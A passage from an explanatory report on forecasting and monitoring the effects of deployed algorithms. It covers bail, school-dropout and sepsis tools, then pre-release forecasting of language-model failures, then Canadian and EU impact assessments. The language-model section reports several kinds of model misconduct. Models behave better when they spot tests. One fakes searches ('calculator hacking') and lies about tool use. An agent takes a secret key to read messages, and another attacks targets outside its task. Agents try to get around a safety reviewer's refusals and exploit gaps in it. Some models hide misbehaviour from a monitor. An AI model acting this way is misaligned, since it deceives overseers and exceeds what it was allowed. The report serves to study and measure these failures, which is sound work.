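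These results are much less encouraging than those of the simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, but the two studies tested different things. The simulation assumed that courts would follow an algorithm and that the choice was between release and jail. In Dane County, officials often disregarded the recommendations, and people could pay their bail and leave. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. One analysis of 22 observational studies found that people were somewhat less likely to go to jail or reoffend where such tools were in use, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

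### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System used more than 40 facts about each pupil to predict whether they would finish high school on time. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, checked its predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders. The area under the curve was 0.80. About 97% of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk.

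To measure the effect of the labels, the researchers used a regression discontinuity, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off. Pupils got the high-risk label if their predicted chance of graduating was below roughly 0.755. A pupil at 0.75 and another at 0.76 are nearly the same, but schools were advised to help the first before the second. If the label leads to useful help, graduation rates should be higher just below the cut-off than just above it.

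The high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.0 to 11.6. An effect of 5 points would be valuable, roughly the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are also compatible with no effect. The estimate comes from 1,888 pupils near the cut-off, so it provides little evidence about the effect on pupils at much higher risk.

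According to Liu and colleagues, the state never told schools exactly how to act on the scores and kept no systematic record of the help that pupils received. So it could not tell whether anything had gone wrong, or what. A weak effect could mean that schools ignored the labels, that they had no help to offer, or that the help did not work. In an earlier randomised trial of warning systems in 73 American schools, chronic absence fell slightly within a year, but suspensions and low grades did not change.

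Perdomo and colleagues question whether schools need individual scores. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, and the researchers could identify pupils just as suitable for help using only facts about schools and districts. This argument depends on help working equally well for all pupils who are not already very likely to graduate. If some pupils benefit much more than others, individual information could still be useful, but schools would have to use it to predict who would benefit rather than who is at risk of dropping out.

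### Monitoring a system that works

Once a system is in use, a warning that leads people to prevent the predicted event looks like a false alarm in the records. Suppose a hospital's software warns of septic shock in 100 patients, 40 of whom would go into shock under ordinary care. Staff have time to give extra treatment to 80 of the 100.

| | Patients | Would go into shock under ordinary care | Actually go into shock |
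|---|---|---|---|
| Extra treatment | 80 | 32 | 8 |
| Ordinary care | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 16 |

The records contain 84 apparent false alarms, but 24 of those were emergencies that the staff prevented. A model retrained on these records could learn that such patients are safe, as the pneumonia model did with asthma patients.

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) describes a real sepsis tool that estimates a patient's risk of shock under standard care alone. To check that estimate, a hospital could look only at the patients who received no extra treatment and use the same weighting as the lender. If staff missed 20 of the 100 patients purely for lack of time, each patient had a 20% chance of receiving only standard care. If 8 of those 20 went into shock, the weighting gives 8 / 0.2 = 40, which is the right number for all 100. But staff are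 more likely to treat the patients who look worst. The untreated patients are then healthier than the rest, and the hospital's figure is too low unless it can correct for everything that influenced the staff's choice.

A hospital can avoid relying on that correction by withholding some alerts at random. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) discusses this choice between observational data, which come from ordinary practice, and interventional data, which come from deliberately changing it. Random withholding gives a much cleaner comparison, but patients may miss a warning that would have saved them. It is easier to defend for follow-up appointment reminders than for sepsis alerts, and easier at the start, when nobody knows whether the alerts help.

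Where withholding alerts would be wrong, a hospital can at least record every alert, along with the treatments and outcomes that van Amsterdam and colleagues want tracked. A change in the patient mix or data format can then prompt a check before anyone is harmed, as it might have done for the kidney model. The total number of patients who go into shock is also worth tracking, though it can change for reasons unrelated to the software. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many calls for such oversight, but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models.

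## Forecasting how a language model will behave after release

Before replacing its chatbot, a company can replay old conversations with the new model to estimate how often it will lie, give dangerous help or exceed its instructions in ordinary use. This is similar to a hospital silently testing a new model on current patients. Most of these chatbot failures are rare, but even a very rare failure will happen many times when a model answers billions of messages.

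### What difficult tests cannot measure

Developers usually test a new model on prompts they expect to cause failures. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 10 of 100 such prompts. If one conversation in 1,000 resembles these prompts, the model will give about 10 harmful replies per 100,000 conversations. If only one in 100,000 does, the rate will be about 0.1 per 100,000. The test does not measure how common such conversations are, and it misses failures on prompts that nobody thought to include.

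Tests on difficult prompts can even give the wrong order for how common different failures are in real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 failed on 15.9% of difficult prompts about hate and 6.6% of those about sexual content. In real use, forbidden sexual content was more common, at 53 per 100,000 replies compared with 38 for hate.

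A random sample of real conversations avoids this problem but must be very large to detect rare failures. If a model fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. A developer who finds no failures in 100,000 conversations can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3 per 100,000. At that rate, a billion conversations would contain about 30,000 failures.

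Models can also often tell a test from real use, and may behave better when they recognize a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked which came from tests. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of standard tests, and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests.

### Replaying past conversations

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, call their alternative deployment simulation. It has five steps:

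1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and remove the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. For each kind of misbehaviour, the researchers settle on fixed instructions for a grader, which is itself a language model. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
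5. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts and software built on OpenAI's models, so the results are weaker evidence about a chatbot a lender has set up for its customers.

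The rate of some kinds of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. There were only 13 such changes. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 correctly (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for difficult prompts. Three of the six misses for difficult prompts concerned extremist content. Every model had a perfect score on those prompts, so the test could not detect any change.

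The simulation also forecasts the rates of misbehaviour themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the predicted and actual rates across 60 forecasts, with the median forecast wrong by a factor of 1.5. The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times as common as others, and a forecaster who knew only which were common and which were rare would also get a high correlation.

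The audit would have caught one new problem before release. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something, a behavior called calculator hacking. The researchers knew of no other new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT during the period, so this is encouraging but limited evidence that audits find new problems.

### Where the forecasts failed

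The researchers registered their main test for GPT-5.4 before they looked at the outcomes. It compared the simulation with the simplest possible forecast, which is that every rate will stay the same as for the previous model. If the grader flags K of N real replies, a forecast p receives the score

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

where lower is better. The simulation scored better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). The table gives four of the results, per 100,000 replies.

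| Misbehaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was excellent, and nobody could have derived it from the old rate. But calculator hacking was 21 times as common as predicted. Its rate tripled, while a developer who trusted the forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

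Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat the old rates in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. This is less reassuring than it may seem, because using the old rates as a forecast assumes no change, which is bound to do badly where the change is large, and a developer does not know in advance which cases those will be.

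The researchers registered forecasts in March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, then replaced them in April after improving the simulation. They had not yet seen the outcomes, but the model was already in use. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two mistakes. One was a mistyped old rate for fabricated facts, which had made their method look better. The other had weakened the forecasts from difficult prompts. With both corrected, the simulation still predicted rates better than difficult prompts did for 6 of 9 kinds of forbidden content (p = 0.047), but the researchers no longer count this as a confirmed prediction.

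### Tracing the errors

A forecast can fail because the simulation is unrealistic or because people have different conversations with the new model. The researchers separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 twice, once on users' old conversations with GPT-5.2 and once on users' conversations with GPT-5.4.

- The second run and real use involve the same model and the same kind of conversation, so a difference between them comes from the simulation.
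- The two runs use the same model and the same simulation, so a difference between them comes from the conversations.

Errors from an unrealistic simulation and from using older conversations can cancel out. If the first halves the estimated rate of a behavior and the second doubles it, the forecast will be right by luck.

Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfectly realistic one, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT users, which they have since fixed. Rates also often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, so using only the most recent conversations might improve the forecasts. However, OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during these periods,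 which could explain some of the variation.

OpenAI now uses the method for new releases, but checking the forecasts has proved difficult. It published estimates for GPT-5.5 based on conversations with GPT-5.4, but by the time it released GPT-5.6, it had changed the simulation too much to compare those estimates fairly with what had happened. OpenAI did report how realistic the simulation was, though this doesn't measure how well it forecasts. When it simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

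Outsiders cannot replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using the private conversations. Forecasts based on the public conversations were still right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. An independent auditor could use public conversations for a rough check, at least of chatbots.

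### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Replaying conversations cannot measure very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit for its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages, and a failure at that rate would still occur about 5,000 times in a billion messages. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gives a method for estimating risks that have not yet appeared in testing.

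Their method starts from the fact that a language model can answer the same query differently each time. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a reply to it shows the behaviour in question. A query that has produced only refusals may have a probability of 1 in 10,000, and this number is informative even though no test has failed. Among more queries, the riskiest one will tend to have a higher probability. The researchers found that this growth often follows a regular pattern:

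log(1/n) = a × ψ + b, where ψ = −log(−log p)

Here p is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest values in the test and extend the line to larger n. On this line, −log p shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold. In the following invented example, the developer has tested 1,000 queries and the factor is 3/4.

| Number of queries | −log₁₀ p | Probability for the riskiest query |
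|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.27 | 5% |

If each query gets one reply, the same curve also gives the chance that at least one reply goes wrong, which is 1 − Π(1 − p_i). This chance can be high even if each reply is very unlikely to go wrong. With 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a bad reply, it is 63%.

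Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were. The average error on the logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. This happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

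The method assumes that queries after release come from the same source as the test queries, which is false if attackers learn which queries work. It also assumes that the extreme tail follows the pattern of the ten highest values. The researchers checked forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, but a popular chatbot would require going much further. In most experiments they measured the probability of one fixed sentence, because that takes little computation. A model that gave the same dangerous instructions in other words would have looked safer than it was.

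### Measuring a rare reply directly

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, remove the need for a fixed sentence. They make an unsafe copy of the model by adding a pattern to its activations that makes harmful replies more likely. They then sample replies from the copy and correct for the change:

estimated risk = (1/k) × Σ h_i × p(reply i) / q(reply i)

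Here k is the number of replies, h_i is 1 if a grader judges reply i harmful and 0 if not, p is the probability of that reply under the original model, and q is its probability under the copy. A lender can use similar weights to judge a new rule from old decisions. Suppose 50 of 500 replies from the copy are harmful, and each of the 50 was 1,000 times as likely under the copy as under the original model. The estimated rate of harmful replies from the original model is 50 / 1,000 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 replies from the original model would have a 95% chance of including no harmful ones.

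In their tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly. It requires access to the model's internal values, and its estimates are only as good as the grader. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, without the unsafe copy. As they sample, they keep shifting effort towards half-written replies for which the model's internal values suggest a failure is likely.

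Angell and colleagues also found that a single reply is weak evidence of how safe a model is. Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once, but gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them when it answered each 10,000 times. Wording also mattered. Microsoft's Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful reply to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning. A developer therefore has to test many wordings of a request before it can forecast how the model will respond to that request in use.

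### Agents that use tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model is an agent that edits files, runs programs and sends messages. The new model may take an action that the old one never took, and there is no record of what would have happened next. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to forecast.

Williams and colleagues use a second language model to write the reply that each tool would have given. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used a coding agent. The tool simulator could consult several things:

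- the original session, including any errors or failed connections
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of earlier tool requests and replies
- network services that it could read but not change

To test realism, another model acted as judge and had to pick the real continuation from a pair in which the other was simulated. A judge that could not tell them apart would choose the simulated one half the time. It chose the simulated one in 11.6% of cases without these aids and in 49.5% with all of them, though the researchers had adjusted the simulator over several rounds to do well on this test. In later releases, with newer models as agent and judge, the figure was about 42%, so the judge did only somewhat better than chance.

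OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 replayed coding tasks. A monitor rated misbehaviour from 0 to 4, where level 3 is something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times at level 3 and Sol 73 times. Neither model reached level 4, which involves a broader misaligned plan. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages.

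The difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but it may overstate Astra's improvement. Astra's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. When the tasks where either model did so are excluded, Astra still has about 57% fewer level-3 flags. The monitor's reliance on written reasoning is harder to correct for, because OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals misbehaviour less often than Sol's. Some of the reduction in flags could therefore come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

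A low rate in ordinary work also doesn't guarantee a low rate in unusual work. The card includes an AISI test that gave Astra very hard simulated cybersecurity tasks, with internet access apparently left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Replaying employees' coding sessions would be very unlikely to produce such a situation, so developers still need difficult tests to find out what a model does in one.

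### Checking an action before it happens

A tool simulator predicts the result of an action without carrying it out. Developers can use a similar prediction to protect real work by having a second model evaluate an agent's action before it happens. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has such a check, called Auto-review, which blocks certain commands if the second model classifies them as unsafe.

Such a check depends on predicting what the command would do. A command to delete a folder may look the same whether the folder holds temporary files or the only copy of a lender's records. A reviewer that could first run the command in a copy of the workspace, as the tool simulator can, would see which files it deletes. A copy helps much less with a payment or an email, because the important effects happen outside the workspace.

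OpenAI's published test of Auto-review measures what agents do after a refusal, not how often the reviewer judges correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a very similar command. It exploited gaps in a badly configured version of the check in 0.3% of runs, while Astra neither tried to get around the refusal nor exploited the gaps.

### Harm and changing users

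A forecast of how often a failure will happen does not measure how much harm it will do. GPT-5.4 presented uncertain information as certain in 247 of every 100,000 replies, and reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in about 5. If the second failure does 100 times as much harm on average, it causes more harm in total. OpenAI's severity levels for coding agents partly address this, but they grade the action rather than its effects on people. The same wrong answer about a loan might do one person no harm and lead another to miss a deadline for appeal.

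Users also adapt to a new model, changing what they ask it. Deployment simulation misses this because it tests the new model on conversations that people had with the old one. Someone who finds that a model can handle a whole tax return may stop checking its work and hand over their bank login as well. If a wording that gets around a model's refusals spreads online, a request could soon go from one in a million conversations to one in a thousand. Changes in conversations caused only modest errors within the GPT-5 series, but Williams and colleagues warn that this may not hold when a new model can do much more than the last. Releasing a model to a few randomly chosen users first would reveal some of these changes, but not those that depend on millions of people using it.

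## Impact assessments before deployment

Even deployers that can estimate a system's effects in advance may have little reason to do so, especially if bad results would delay the launch. Canada and the European Union therefore require some deployers to write an impact assessment, which describes the system, the people it will affect, how it might harm them and what safeguards the deployer will use. A lender might realise, for example, that other people's late payments sometimes end up on an applicant's file, and decide to let applicants confirm their data before scoring them. An assessment can also lead the deployer to add human review, change the decision rule or cancel the launch.

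### A Canadian assessment, answer by answer

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use software to make or support an administrative decision about someone. The assessment is a questionnaire in which riskier answers receive more points.

Employment and Social Development Canada completed an impact assessment twice for a model that sorts claims for Employment Insurance, the country's unemployment benefit. New information about a claimant can require an officer to recalculate the benefit, and the department has had about 300,000 of these recalculations a year since 2013. The model, a random forest, predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close claims in the last group without a review, and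 officers can concentrate on the rest.

The first assessment, Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, covered a single run on old claims. The second, with the same title, covered continuing use. The Open Government Portal, where departments publish these documents, lists their release dates as June 2023 and April 2024.

| Answers that earned points | 2023 | 2024 |
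|---|---|---|
| The project is under intense public scrutiny | 3 | 0 |
| Without the system, service would be slow or inefficient | not asked | 2 |
| The decision concerns social assistance | 1 | 1 |
| The system replaces a human decision (2023) or partly automates it (2024) | 3 | 2 |
| Effects on people and the environment, all "little to no impact", brief and reversible | 6 | 7 |
| The system uses personal information in decisions about the same people | 6 | 6 |
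| The data come from several sources | 4 | 4 |
| The system connects to other IT systems | 0 | 4 |
| Security level, control and collection of the data | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 27 | 30 |
| Impact level | II | I |

In both years, more than half of the points came from questions about data. The department rated every effect on people as small, so those effects added few points. Neither version included a question about how many people the system would affect.

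### From a score to duties

The impact level depends on the score as a percentage of the maximum. Level I goes up to 25%, Level II to 50%, Level III to 75% and Level IV to 100%. The spring 2024 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had a maximum of 126 points, so 30 points came to 24%. The 2023 form presumably had a lower maximum, which would explain why 27 points put the project in Level II.

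A second score, for mitigation, counts safeguards such as audit trails and a way to challenge decisions. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points can deduct 15% from its risk score. In 2024 this department earned 29 of 46, or 63%, so it got no deduction.

The change of level removed several duties.

| | Level II (2023) | Level I (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside review | At least one expert, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal | None |
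| Notice to the public | Plain-language notice wherever people use the service | None |
| Explanation | With every decision that denies a benefit | A general one, published for common results |
| Staff training | Documentation of how the system works | None |
| Human involvement in each decision | Not required | Not required |

At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. Level IV systems also need approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

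The project dropped to Level I because of one changed answer. In 2023 the department said the project was in an area of intense public scrutiny, and in 2024 it said it was not. Answering "yes" again would have brought the total to 33, or 26%, and kept the project in Level II, if that answer still carried 3 points. The department may have had a good reason for the change, and it added 4 points to its own score by reporting the connection to other IT systems. But the system lost its outside review at the same time as it went from a single run on old claims to a permanent programme.

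The department also said in both years that its model would not be difficult to interpret or explain, which is harder to defend. A random forest is much harder to follow than a single decision tree, and the department reported that the system could not produce reasons for its decisions. The two questions about the algorithm were worth 6 points together in 2024, so a different answer to the question about interpretability would probably have added 3, again enough for Level II.

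### Forecast and outcome

The 2023 assessment forecast that about 10% of recalculations would change a claimant's benefit. It reported that the model identified unchanged claims with "an accuracy of 90%". In the worst case, the model would close the claim of an underpaid claimant, who would lose an estimated 300 dollars at the median or 900 dollars on average.

The 90% figure is less informative than it looks. If it means that 90% of the claims the model closes need no change, the model does no better than closing claims at random would, because 90% of all claims need no change. It may instead mean that the model correctly closes 90% of the claims that need no change, or 81 of the 90 such claims in every 100. If it also closed 2 of the 10 claims that need a change, about 2% of its closures would be wrong, and if it closed 9 of them, 10% would be wrong.

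*Reducing Employment Insurance Backlog* (Employment and Social Development Canada, 2023) reports that the project had gone through peer review and that the model had successfully completed over 40,000 claims in July 2023. It does not give the number of errors. If all of these claims were closures, the two error rates would imply that roughly 1,000 or 4,000 were wrong, some in the claimant's favour.

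The department still lists the model as current in *How we use advanced analytics, automation and other technologies to improve services*. The 2024 assessment repeats the 90% figure but drops the estimate of a mistake's effect on a claimant. To justify its ratings for rights and for equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy, the department used a paragraph about reducing the backlog, which it repeated across six answers in all. The paragraph explains why the department wanted the model but gives no reason to expect its effects on people to be small.

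Neither document records a change to the model as a result of the assessment. Both describe the project as already in its implementation phase, and the first came out only weeks before the model completed the 40,000 claims. Departments are supposed to fill in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when changes are easiest, and again before launch, but they have to publish only the final version. An early assessment could have changed the design without the published version showing it.

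The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has grown to 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points, and it covers new subjects, including how well the system performs for different groups of people. However, under its instructions, departments choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. A department that has never checked whether its system works badly for disabled people can therefore get a lower risk score than one that checked and found a problem. Giving unknown answers the highest score would encourage departments to investigate.

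### Three European duties

In Europe, Article 35 of the GDPR, which uses no score, requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before processing personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. This expressly includes systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so the invented lender would need an assessment. The organisation must describe the processing and its purpose, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out measures against them. Where appropriate, it must also ask the people affected or their representatives for their views. If the risk would stay high despite the measures, it must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing.

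Article 27 of the AI Act adds a fundamental rights impact assessment for many high-risk systems. Public bodies must carry one out, as must private organisations that provide public services, which Recital 96 of the Act links to areas such as education, healthcare, social services and housing. The law firm Freshfields explains that the duty also covers any deployer that uses AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance, but not systems that serve as safety components in critical infrastructure. A bank therefore has to assess its loan model, while an ordinary private employer that screens job applicants does not have to assess its software under this article. The assessment must contain:

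- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often the deployer will use it
- the groups of people it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- how people will oversee it
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain

The deployer must complete the assessment before it first uses the system, and must update the information in the assessment when that information changes. In similar cases, the deployer may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. It must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. Article 27 does not itself require publication, consultation of the people affected or an outside reviewer.

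The two assessments overlap, and the original Act said only that the second should "complement" the first. Under the 2026 amendment, deployers can refer to the relevant parts of their data protection assessment or copy them in. A bank that has already analysed the effects of errors in its files need not do so again, but it must still cover whatever the first assessment left out, such as the effect of a refusal on an applicant's family. The EU's AI Office will provide a template questionnaire. Copying is sensible if the text answers the question, but a deployer can easily copy text that doesn't answer it, as the Canadian case shows.

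The amendment postponed Article 27 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and the exemption for older systems could delay some assessments much longer. Until Article 27 applies, the main assessment duty for most deployers comes from Article 35 of the GDPR.

The third duty applies after a system is on the market. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on their performance throughout their lifetime, some of which may come from deployers. Providers must base the monitoring on a plan. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template, which the amendment made voluntary. Article 72 was not postponed, but providers have to monitor compliance with requirements that were, so it can have little effect on Annex III systems before December 2027.

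Article 72 does not require anyone to compare the deployer's forecast with what happened. The provider checks whether its system still meets the Act's requirements, such as accuracy. As the radiotherapy example showed, a model can remain accurate, or even seem to improve, while its use harms patients. The deployer is better placed to notice such harm, but Article 27 requires it to keep its assessment up to date, not to check whether its forecast was right.

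### Looking for effects nobody has listed

A questionnaire can draw attention only to the kinds of harm its designers included. Asking the people a system will affect can reveal others. An unemployed claimant might point out that a missing 300 dollars can mean a late rent payment, which an analyst who sees only the median loss could easily overlook. The Employment Insurance team consulted its legal, privacy and policy offices but reported no outside consultation in either assessment. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, the public record of the second assessment, also lists the unions as consulted, but they can speak for the officers and not necessarily for claimants.

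Canada now gives more weight to consultation, which was worth 2 of the 46 mitigation points in 2024 and is now worth 10 of 77. The questions now cover when the consultation took place, what concerns it raised and how the department will address them. Consultation is still limited, because people know the problems of the present system better than those of a system that does not exist yet, and the people with the most to lose may be the hardest to reach.

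In scenario writing, participants imagine the new system in use. Each participant chooses a person, describes what the system does to them, and works out step by step how that person and others respond. In the benefits case, one story might begin with a wrongly closed claim. The claimant assumes that an officer has checked it and doesn't ask for a review. As a safeguard, the department has an officer recalculate any claim a client asks about, but people who make this assumption might never ask. An analyst can collect many such stories and look for harms missing from the official list. A vivid story isn't evidence that a harm is likely, so the deployer still has to estimate how often it would happen.

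An analyst can use a language model to produce scenarios much faster. Given a description of the system, the model can be asked about every combination of, say, six groups of claimants, three kinds of error and five areas of life, which makes 90 prompts. This reduces the chance of overlooking a group. But the model draws on harms that people have already written about and may lack information about how a particular benefits office works, so many of its suggestions are likely to be generic, repetitive or wrong. It seems best used to prepare questions for claimants and officers, not as a substitute for consulting them. Recording the suggestions before launch and comparing them with later complaints and errors would be a better test of a method's value than counting the harms it suggests.

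### What publication has achieved

Canadian departments had published 22 assessments by August 2024, nearly half of them concerning immigration, according to Kaye (2024) in *AI Governance on the Ground*. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) describes a register, released in November 2025, of over 400 systems from 42 institutions. The register includes research and trials, while the directive covers only systems in use that contribute to decisions about clients, so the difference does not prove that departments are breaking the rules. But Scassa notes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that the required assessments are meant to be on the government's portal, "and some are", which suggests that others are missing.

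Benoit Deshaies, an official who helps oversee the process, told Kaye that the assessments had improved in five years but still varied in quality. IT departments often completed the early ones without help from experts in law or social effects. Departments do not have to work with his team, but he thought those that did produced more robust assessments.

The clearest benefit Kaye reports is to immigration lawyers such as William Tao, for whom the assessments are the main public source of information about software that helps process their clients' applications. Alongside its assessment of a tool that sorts applications for a youth work programme, the immigration department published its analysis of how the tool affects people of different sexes and ages. Lawyers learned from this that travel history, medical requests and country of origin influenced how the tool categorised applicants, so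 they can check whether those facts are correct in a client's file. This is evidence that publication helps people contest decisions, but not that the assessment made the department change its tool.

Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, are more critical of the new register. They argue that it emphasises technical descriptions over the setting in which officials use a system, and so presents AI as a reliable tool rather than as decision-making that people can contest. They warn that it could become "a performative compliance exercise" unless its design changes. The benefits assessments have some of the same weakness, because a claimant can learn from them that the model is a random forest with an audit trail, but not which facts make it close a claim.

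### Whether deployers can assess themselves

A department that wants to clear a backlog has an interest in finding its model harmless. Kaye points out that self-assessed scores can also mislead through honest error or misinterpretation. In Canada, the department's answers also determine whether an outside expert examines the system, so a department that underestimates the risk enough to reach Level I avoids the review most likely to correct its estimate.

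The main argument for self-assessment is that the deployer knows its system best and that others can later check a written forecast. The benefits case partly supports this. The department published its answers, so anyone can see that it changed its mind about public scrutiny and can compare its estimate of a 900-dollar average loss with real cases.

The department can make the comparison because agents recheck a random sample of the claims that the model expects to stay the same. Suppose they recheck 1,000 of the 40,000 and find 30 underpaid by an average of 900 dollars. About 1,200 of the 40,000 claimants would then be owed roughly 1.1 million dollars in total. Allowing for chance, the true number of claimants would probably be between 800 and 1,600. If the department published these results each year, outsiders could judge both the model and the forecast.

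A rating of "little to no impact" cannot be checked against later results, because nobody has said what result would prove it wrong. Such checks work only for forecasts that state how many people a system will affect, how often it will be wrong and how much harm each mistake will do them. They also depend on who can see the forecast. Canada publishes its assessments, while a European bank will send its own to a regulator, which would have to do the checking itself. In either system, having outsiders review a random sample of the low-risk ratings would give deployers a reason to answer carefully, and would take much less work than reviewing them all.
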